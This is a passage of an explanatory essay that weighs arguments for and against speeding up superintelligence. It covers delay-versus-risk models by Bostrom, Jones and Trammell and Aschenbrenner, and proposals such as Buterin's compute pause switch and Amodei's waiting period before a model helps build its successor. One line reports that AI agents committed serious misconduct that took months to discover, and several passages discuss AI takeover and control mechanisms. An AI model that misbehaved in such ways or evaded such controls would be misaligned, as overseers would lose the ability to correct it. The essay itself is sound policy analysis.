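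Western companies also release open models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

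American businesses have adopted the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

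The chairs therefore object to who makes the models rather than to open weights. Their proposals could make American companies less dependent on China, and would protect against a hidden flaw or loyalty in a Chinese model. But they would do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

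## Whether technological progress lowers the total danger

Restrictions on powerful AI can give people time to build defences, but many optimists think the delay does great harm. They say that technology has made life safer so far, that advanced AI will reduce other dangers such as war and pandemics, and that people die every day whom AI could have saved. These claims are separate, so someone can accept that technological progress ended smallpox and still doubt that a superintelligence would prevent a war.

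### What past progress shows

Kurzweil devotes a chapter of his 2024 book to how life has improved, and the evidence on disease strongly supports him. In 1800, more than 40% of children died before age five, compared with about 4% today. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

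The record on violence is less clear. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries. In western Europe, annual murders per 100,000 people fell from dozens in the late Middle Ages to about one. Trends in war are harder to judge because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, so several quiet decades are weak evidence of a decline. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

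Kurzweil is also encouraged that there has been no nuclear war. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) counts at least two occasions when one person prevented one. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, who was monitoring Soviet early-warning satellites, correctly judged that an alert about incoming American missiles was false.

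Survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 would still have been 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 92%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Survivors will also never find an extinction in their own past, however dangerous it was, and philosophers disagree about how far this selection effect weakens the evidence. This effect matters less for disasters that would leave many survivors, as most nuclear wars probably would, and near misses such as Petrov's leave records that people can study.

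Progress has also created most of the danger that now remains. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. They take 0.1% a year as the present risk from human activity, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. That is at least 870 times the natural risk. If both figures are roughly right, technology has made human extinction much more likely, even though it has made ordinary life much safer.

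### What a ten-year delay costs

Background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe from nuclear war, pandemics and everything else except the arrival of superintelligence. Transition risk is the one-time risk of catastrophe from first building superintelligence. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year, that transition risk is 10% today, and that a superintelligence that goes well removes all background risk.

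If people build advanced AI now, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If they wait ten years, humanity has a 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990, chance of surviving the wait and then faces a new transition risk, *p*. Waiting is better if 0.990 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.9, so *p* must be below about 9.1%. Ten years of safety research would therefore have to reduce the transition risk by only about a tenth.

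The result is very different if the aim is to save people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, ignoring background risk, the share of people who survive a ten-year wait is 0.9925¹⁰, or about 0.927. If AI would end ordinary death, waiting saves more people only if 0.927 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.9, so *p* must be below about 3%. Including background risk lowers the limit to 2%.

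In general, if transition risk starts at *p*₀ and AI would end a yearly loss of *m*, a delay of *T* years is worthwhile only if transition risk falls below 1 − (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *m*)^*T*. The table gives this limit for a ten-year delay.

| Yearly loss that AI would end | Transition risk starts at 1% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.5% (a higher background risk) | no reduction is enough | 5.4% | 47.4% |
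| 0.75% (ordinary death) | no reduction is enough | 3.0% | 46.1% |
| 0.85% (ordinary death and 0.1% background risk) | no reduction is enough | 2.0% | 45.5% |

People who think transition risk is high therefore have good reason to wait, even if they care only about those now alive. Someone who accepts Belrose and Pope's figure of 1% has little reason to wait ten years, because safety research would have to remove nearly all of that 1% just to make up for the background risk of those years.

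The example also assumes that AI removes the other dangers. If it removed only half of the background risk, the 9.1% limit would rise to about 9.5%. If it removed none, waiting would add no background risk, so any delay that lowered transition risk would improve humanity's chance of survival. Finally, the example assumes that people use the ten years to learn how to make AI safer. If they learn nothing, the delay only adds to the losses.

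### The argument for moving faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the total of δ over all future time. If technology advances at speed *v*, humanity spends time d*A*/*v* at each level, so *X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*, and doubling the speed halves *X*.

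If a dangerous period lasts a century and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5%. If people develop the same technologies in fifty years at the same yearly risk, the total is 4.9%. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely. Stopping progress doesn't help, since even a small yearly risk adds up if it lasts forever.

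This model doesn't explain why later technology would be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. People consume *C* = *Ax*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption they keep. The yearly risk is δ = *kA*^α*x*^β, so better technology raises it and giving up consumption lowers it. When people are poor, an extra dollar is worth a lot, so the planner accepts the danger. As they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics.

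The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. With γ = 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a risk of about 0.1% today, humanity has about a 65% chance of survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years of risk. This gain is small compared with a transition risk of several per cent.

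In this example, the planner spends nothing on safety until about the middle of this century. In the long run, the yearly risk falls at (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate. With the numbers that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose (α = 1 and β = 2), that is 0.4% a year, so the risk takes about 170 years to halve.

The argument works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear arsenals, but much of the danger from superintelligence may come from building it for the first time. To cover this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly risk by *v*^ζ, where *v* is the speed of progress. If policy stays the same, the total risk from developing a given set of technologies is then proportional to *v*^(ζ − 1). If ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, because an experiment with a 10% chance of disaster is just as dangerous this year as next year.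 If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk. This could happen if companies ran several dangerous experiments at once, without time to learn from any of them.

Faster development reduces risks that accumulate with time. If each step instead carries a fixed risk, going faster doesn't reduce the total, and it does harm if people need time between steps to correct mistakes. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article that draws on the model, misses this distinction. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks.

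In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop superintelligence, because people can slow one technology while speeding up others.

### Doubts that the danger will pass

The hope that humanity is going through a temporary "time of perils" needs more support than it usually gets, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2022 paper. Suppose each century has a value of *v* and a risk *r* of extinction. If the risk never changes, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that value to five centuries, a gain of only one, because the same risk returns in the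 next century.

A very long future therefore requires the risk to drop a long way and stay low. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years, the average yearly risk would have to be about 0.00007%, roughly 1,400 times lower than the 0.1% in the worked example. Optimists who expect superintelligence to remove background risk are predicting such a drop, and they need to explain what would keep the risk so low.

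Thorstad also criticised an early draft by Aschenbrenner in which danger grew with consumption, pointing out that the most feared risks, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from technology. The newer model makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it withstands Thorstad's criticism. But the model still relies on a planner who understands the danger and can act for everyone.

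Some economic models predict that richer societies will put more weight on safety, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that these models seem consistent with the data. But wealth may not help when countries are rivals. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, objects that fear of conquest can lead rich countries to spend money on dangerous technology, however much they consume. During the Cold War, for example, two of the most powerful countries in history built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh examined why markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction. Much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people who aren't yet born.

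The response could also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if developers fix an AI's values before society recognises the danger, people may never take the precautions that the model predicts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace nobody can speed up. After *t* years, technology has raised the danger in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*, while safety measures have reduced it by a factor of (1 + *t*)². If *k* is less than 1, humanity may survive forever, but if faster progress raises *k* above 1, catastrophe is certain. This is the main worry about rapid AI development, since laws and treaties don't automatically speed up with the technology.

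### How much risk prosperity is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% × 6), so it is worth having. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should stop at once.

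If the risk is 1% a year, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How long this takes depends on γ. With γ = 1, they use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

Jones then considers a single gamble, which is closer to the idea of transition risk. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Immediate infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%, because extra money soon does little to improve people's lives. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit is 29%. With γ = 3, the three limits are 1.9%, 2.6% and 26.5%.

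On these figures, even unlimited wealth can't justify a transition risk of 10% on its own, but longer lives can. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress.

Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) added it to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in August 2025, found that pausing is best under some assumptions. People could also pay to reduce the risk. Jones's estimate uses the American figure of $10 million per life, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones has since written a paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

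### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, and in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In his 2026 paper he asks the narrower question of what timing would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

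His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

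People can also delay launching superintelligence, and Bostrom uses his second model to calculate for how long. Safety research lowers the transition risk at a rate *r*, and people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in transition risk outweighs the additional deaths from delay. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

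If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If research removes only 1% a year, the paper recommends launching immediately even at 50%, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Very fast research also shortens the wait, since it soon makes AI safe enough to launch.

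These results depend heavily on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year. He gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left has a one in forty chance of dying each year. But most people die late in life, and the death rate for the whole population is about 0.75%. For a delay of a few years, the lower figure is much more accurate. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a transition risk that starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

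| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when transition risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | none |
| Deaths at the actual rate | 0.75% | 6% | nearly 5 years |
| Background risk only | 0.1% | 0.9% | about 22 years |

With realistic death rates, the best choice therefore changes from launching immediately to waiting several years. If only humanity's survival matters, the best wait is two decades. Discounting the future also tends to lengthen the wait in Bostrom's basic model, while the prospect of a much better life after superintelligence shortens it.

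In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they can test the finished system. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before its full release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But whoever is ahead may not have a long enough lead for that pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which the research needed to keep the danger below a fixed limit takes 35.5 months, but the lead is only 12 months.

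### Objections to Bostrom's sums

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Since the gamble would affect everyone, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes it, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

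Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the online comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He said that counting healthy years of life leaves out the fact that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's comparison with surgery has no room for the patient's own wishes.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out separately. He also said that governments already care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. That is true of most spending, but it doesn't follow that voters would accept a substantial chance of having no descendants.

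The model's treatment of death is another weakness. Bostrom notes that the risk in his calculations can stand for the share of people AI is expected to kill. Under the first model, killing 96% of humanity would therefore be acceptable if it gave everyone else 1,400 years of life, a conclusion almost nobody would defend. Jones admits the same problem in his own model, in which a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that the paper omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

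Delay does harm even if these objections are right. An 80-year-old with heart disease has an interest in faster progress, and Bostrom is right that most of the harm from waiting falls on the old and the sick. The paper is best read as an estimate of that harm, to be weighed against everything it leaves out.

### What medicine can deliver

The harm from delaying AI depends on how much it would improve medicine, and how soon. Amodei has written about fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. So far, AI has sped up drug design much more than drug testing. The company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and chose it for development in 2021. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient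 in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which would bring the total testing time to eight or nine years.

Bostrom accepts that trials will slow medical progress before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence might shorten trials by predicting a drug's effects more accurately, and governments can approve a product within a year in an emergency, as they did with the Covid vaccines. A treatment for ageing would be harder to test, because researchers would need many years to learn whether it extended people's lives.

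If every cure has to wait for superintelligence, a ten-year delay postpones them all by ten years, however long the trials take. But if weaker AI can find the drugs, doctors can start testing them during the delay, and fewer people die because of the wait. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In reply to someone else, Bostrom wrote that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up without full superintelligence.

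The size of the medical benefit matters as much as its date. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, and research removed 10% of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula it would be best to launch when the transition risk had fallen to about 6% instead of 19%, even with the high death rate he assumes.

### Knowledge as a source of danger

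All of these calculations favour speed less if successful AI creates new dangers. Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* that it would, because a deep enough understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use". Someone who learns how a virus avoids the immune system can use that knowledge to design a gene therapy or a weapon. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and nuclear weapons, and nobody knew how to get one without the other. The mathematician John von Neumann made the same point in 1955, writing that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

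Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that alignment solves only part of the problem. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in the cult's hands. He therefore regards the loss of control over AI as a special case of a wider danger, that science gives people or machines the power to destroy civilisation.

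Nielsen doubts developers can remove the danger by restricting what a model knows. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model performs badly when asked for a human virus. But its makers released it openly, so Nielsen thinks users could easily undo the precaution with further training. There are also strong medical reasons to undo it.

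Even experts can't always predict which discoveries will be dangerous. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would find such surprises ten or a hundred times faster than people do. He admits that he can't prove this. If he could describe a route to disaster in detail, discovering it wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, and publishing it could help someone follow it. He has noticed that people's opinions on the question depend heavily on their training, and he suspects that economists underestimate how much destructive power remains undiscovered in nature.

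If Nielsen is right, AI could raise background risk instead of removing it. Suppose superintelligence arrives safely but raises background risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The ten-year delay in the worked example would then improve humanity's chance of survival even if transition risk rose from 10% to almost 12% in the meantime.

Optimists can reply that the same knowledge also helps defenders, and Nielsen partly agrees. He points out that people dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by making matches safe. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He thinks people might protect buildings against engineered viruses in a similar way. But society can adopt such protections only as fast as its institutions act, so he wants superintelligence to increase what he calls "the supply of safety" as well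 as the supply of discoveries.

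## Which limits on AI development optimists accept

Most of the optimists accept some limits on AI but disagree about how much research those limits should cover, who should impose them and whether anyone could enforce them. Kurzweil and Bill Joy began this argument in 2000, when both were thinking as much about engineered viruses and self-copying machines as about AI.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

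*Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because it is too dangerous. Joy wanted people to restrict dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He reached this view by ruling out the alternatives, arguing that shields against the new technologies would either fail or be as dangerous as the threat, and that escaping into space would leave most people behind.

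Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, but he expected knowledge alone to be enough for the new technologies. Companies were also developing them for profit, so inspectors would struggle to tell a weapons programme from an ordinary product.

Joy's main warning, which he drew from the Manhattan Project, was that a race is very hard to stop once it has begun. The project's scientists started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. In June 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

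His hopeful example was America's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons are hard to develop but easy to copy, so the research could have ended up arming America's enemies. AI models are similar, since training one can cost billions of dollars but copying its weights costs almost nothing. But the 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

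Joy knew that checking compliance would be difficult. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and new protection for trade secrets so that companies would let the inspectors in. He also wanted scientists to follow a strict code of conduct and report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He expected people to strongly resist the loss of privacy.

### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed that people should give up some research, but thought a ban on a whole field would fail. Nanotechnology, for example, develops in many separate industries as they make their products smaller, so a government could not stop it by closing a single project. He said a country that gave up such fields would commit "economic suicide", and that sick people would lose treatments. He also argued that the research would continue underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with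 a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Ray Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only specific designs or uses of a technology. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment but could continue other work on nanotechnology.

The argument about underground research is strong for biology, where a small laboratory may be enough to continue the work. It is weaker for the most advanced AI, because the chips needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. A ban on training the largest models could therefore work until falling costs let smaller groups catch up, even if a permanent ban on AI could not.

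Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2023, when he declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He called its criterion too vague and said that anyone who paused could fall far behind those who did not.

His own approach is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can recognise a machine that copies itself in the wild, but nobody has an equally clear description of a dangerous AI design. The best candidate so far is a system that carries out full recursive self-improvement, and the main proposals of late 2026 focus on this.

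### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who co-founded Extropy Institute, a group promoting the use of technology to overcome human limits, argued against giving up dangerous technologies in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would be disarming themselves. He accepted voluntary limits on specific designs, but wanted open societies to develop the technologies quickly so they would have defences ready.

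More also thought relinquishment was wrong in itself because it would prolong disease and ageing, which he called a "serial extinction" of people one by one. He added that it might not be the right choice even if it improved humanity's chance of survival, because he thought survival alone wasn't enough. This distinguishes him from optimists who defend fast progress because they think it makes people safer.

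In 2004 Max More developed the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a serious threat even before scientists have fully established it. More argued that people should count the benefits lost through a restriction as carefully as the harm it prevents, and keep restrictions in proportion to the size and probability of that harm.

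The proactionary principle can also support strict rules. Suppose a rule costs society $10 billion in lost benefits and makes a $10 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely. It prevents an expected loss of $100 billion, ten times its cost. The result depends on the probability of disaster, which optimists and their critics disagree about. Max More gave extra weight to irreversible harm, but he also gave immediate and well-established threats priority over distant and uncertain ones, which counted against worrying about superintelligence in 2004.

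### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that Joy and the enthusiasts made the same mistake, which *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) describes as tunnel vision. Forecasters extend a technology's path into the future and ignore the people and institutions that will change it.

In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that household supplies of uranium would provide people's heat and light. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century. The country had about 100, because technical problems, costs, protests and regulation got in the way.

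Genetically modified crops met similar resistance. They seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years European campaigners had put up legal and regulatory obstacles, protesters in India had attacked seed companies, and some farmers had dug up their crops because they feared nobody would buy them. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn contaminated other crops.

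Brown and Duguid show that society can slow a technology down, but their examples also suggest that it doesn't reliably slow the most dangerous uses. Protest and regulation helped to stop most of the planned American nuclear power stations, while the Cold War powers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Public pressure also works best on products that people can see, and much of the AI research that now worries Altman and Amodei happens inside companies before any product is released. Brown and Duguid were reassured partly because computers of their time had less language and common sense than a five-year-old, which no longer describes AI well.

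### The Asilomar principles

A limit works only if someone acts on it, something triggers it and compliance can be checked. The Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 provide little of this. They came from a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. One of the 23 principles calls for developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly. The principles don't specify the measures, who decides when a system needs them, or what happens to a company that ignores them.

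An earlier conference at Asilomar had more effect. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks, and the next year the conference agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made safety guidelines a condition of its grants, and could enforce them because so many laboratories relied on its money. The leading AI companies raise their own money, so no public body has similar power over them.

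### Learning from release

Altman has long preferred to release AI gradually and correct it. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in August, he fears both that people will lose control of AI and that attempts to prevent this will concentrate power among too few people. He wants companies to release systems to real users, report incidents and keep making corrections, instead of trying to foresee every problem in a laboratory. He thinks ChatGPT's record with a billion users shows that this works.

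Under this approach, the company acts, faults are corrected once they are discovered, and users, journalists and outside researchers do much of the checking. This works for faults that people can notice and undo, but it can't correct an irreversible disaster. Customers also never see the internal tests in which many of the 2026 incidents happened.

### Liability

Buterin's first choice of rule is liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue for damages. In *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of his January 2025 essay, he considers making users, the companies that provide AI services, and developers liable. He thinks user liability creates the best incentives, because users decide what the AI does and would have a reason to prefer tools they can control over independent agents. But users may be anonymous or too poor to pay, so he sees a case for including the companies.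 He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it.

Liability adapts well to new technology because a court can respond to the harm without predicting which kind of model will cause it. Buterin contrasts this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a strong model for about $6 million, far below that threshold.

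Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. Insurance could help with moderately large disasters, but after an existential catastrophe nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also points out that liability rules mostly don't apply to armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence.

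### A switch for the world's computing power

Bitcoinist quotes Buterin as saying that if he became convinced that the world needed something "more 'muscular' than liability rules", he would build a way to reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He says in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* that a year of emergency preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

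In the most advanced version, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a secure chip that needs three signatures a week to keep running. Three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would provide them. Each set of signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company or army. Consumer devices would keep working as normal. The bodies would withhold their signatures if an AI close to superintelligence began acting in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Inspectors would make random checks on the hardware.

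Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body can stop it. If each body independently had an even chance of recognising a real emergency, the chance that at least one would act would be 87.5%. But if each also had a 2% chance per year of stopping the machines by mistake or for political advantage, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be nearly 6% per year.

A cut would also lose its effect as AI became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI kept falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, efficiency gains would offset a 90% cut in about 11 months and a 99% cut in about 22. Progress would probably slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the calculation supports Buterin's view that the switch is only a stopgap.

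A critic quoted by Coinlive called the plan naive because nobody would enforce it with military power. Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He prefers it to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would win the race and then force China to accept limits, because that could combine the dangers of a race with those of domination. Hardware already in use also lacks the chip that the switch requires, so governments and manufacturers would have to agree on the plan years before the emergency.

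### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. But he thinks companies need to slow down during the most dangerous part of its development.

He proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit them, and give independent evaluators inside the company access similar to an employee's. The government could block training that was too risky. The law would also slow recursive self-improvement by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

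Anthropic already applies a shorter wait to itself. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), the company waits 14 days before a new frontier model can work on its successor, and has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait before using a new model matters more as AI becomes better at research. Suppose the next generation would take 180 days to build with the old model's help, and the company keeps working at that pace during the wait. If the new model then makes the work *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days makes the total build time *w* + (180 − *w*)/*s* days.

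| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |
| 100 times | 2 days | 16 days | 61 days | 91 days |

Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly matters if the speed-up is twofold. If it is a hundredfold, a 14-day wait still allows about 23 generations a year, while a 90-day wait allows only four. The longer wait would prevent the fastest kind of runaway progress, unless companies could avoid it by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

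In 2026 OpenAI sometimes took months to discover serious misconduct by its agents, so even 90 days may not be enough to find a new model's faults. Evaluators inside AI companies could help, but only if they are free to report what they find. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October study.

Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join the company because of a responsible policy to say so to the employers they turned down. He reports that other companies become much more interested in a policy once a few recruits have done this. This may work for undemanding policies, but a company that waits 90 days alone may lose its lead, so he wants a law.

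### A Californian version

On 8 December 2026 the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with a similar waiting period. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, a developer could test the model, use it for safety work and sell it to customers, but not use it to automate research. This requirement would be harder to avoid than a rule about much stronger models, because even a small change would restart the waiting period.

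The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a developer can spend on frontier research. Research could still grow as the developer's total computing power grew. If a developer doubled its computing power every year, a cap that halved the research share would set its research computing back by one year.

### How Altman changed his position

Altman has changed his views on regulation more than once. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

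In "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" but described a change people can live with. He expected new wonders to become routine and thought people would adapt as they had after the Industrial Revolution. He already saw a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in the way AI helped researchers. He proposed solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but set no limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

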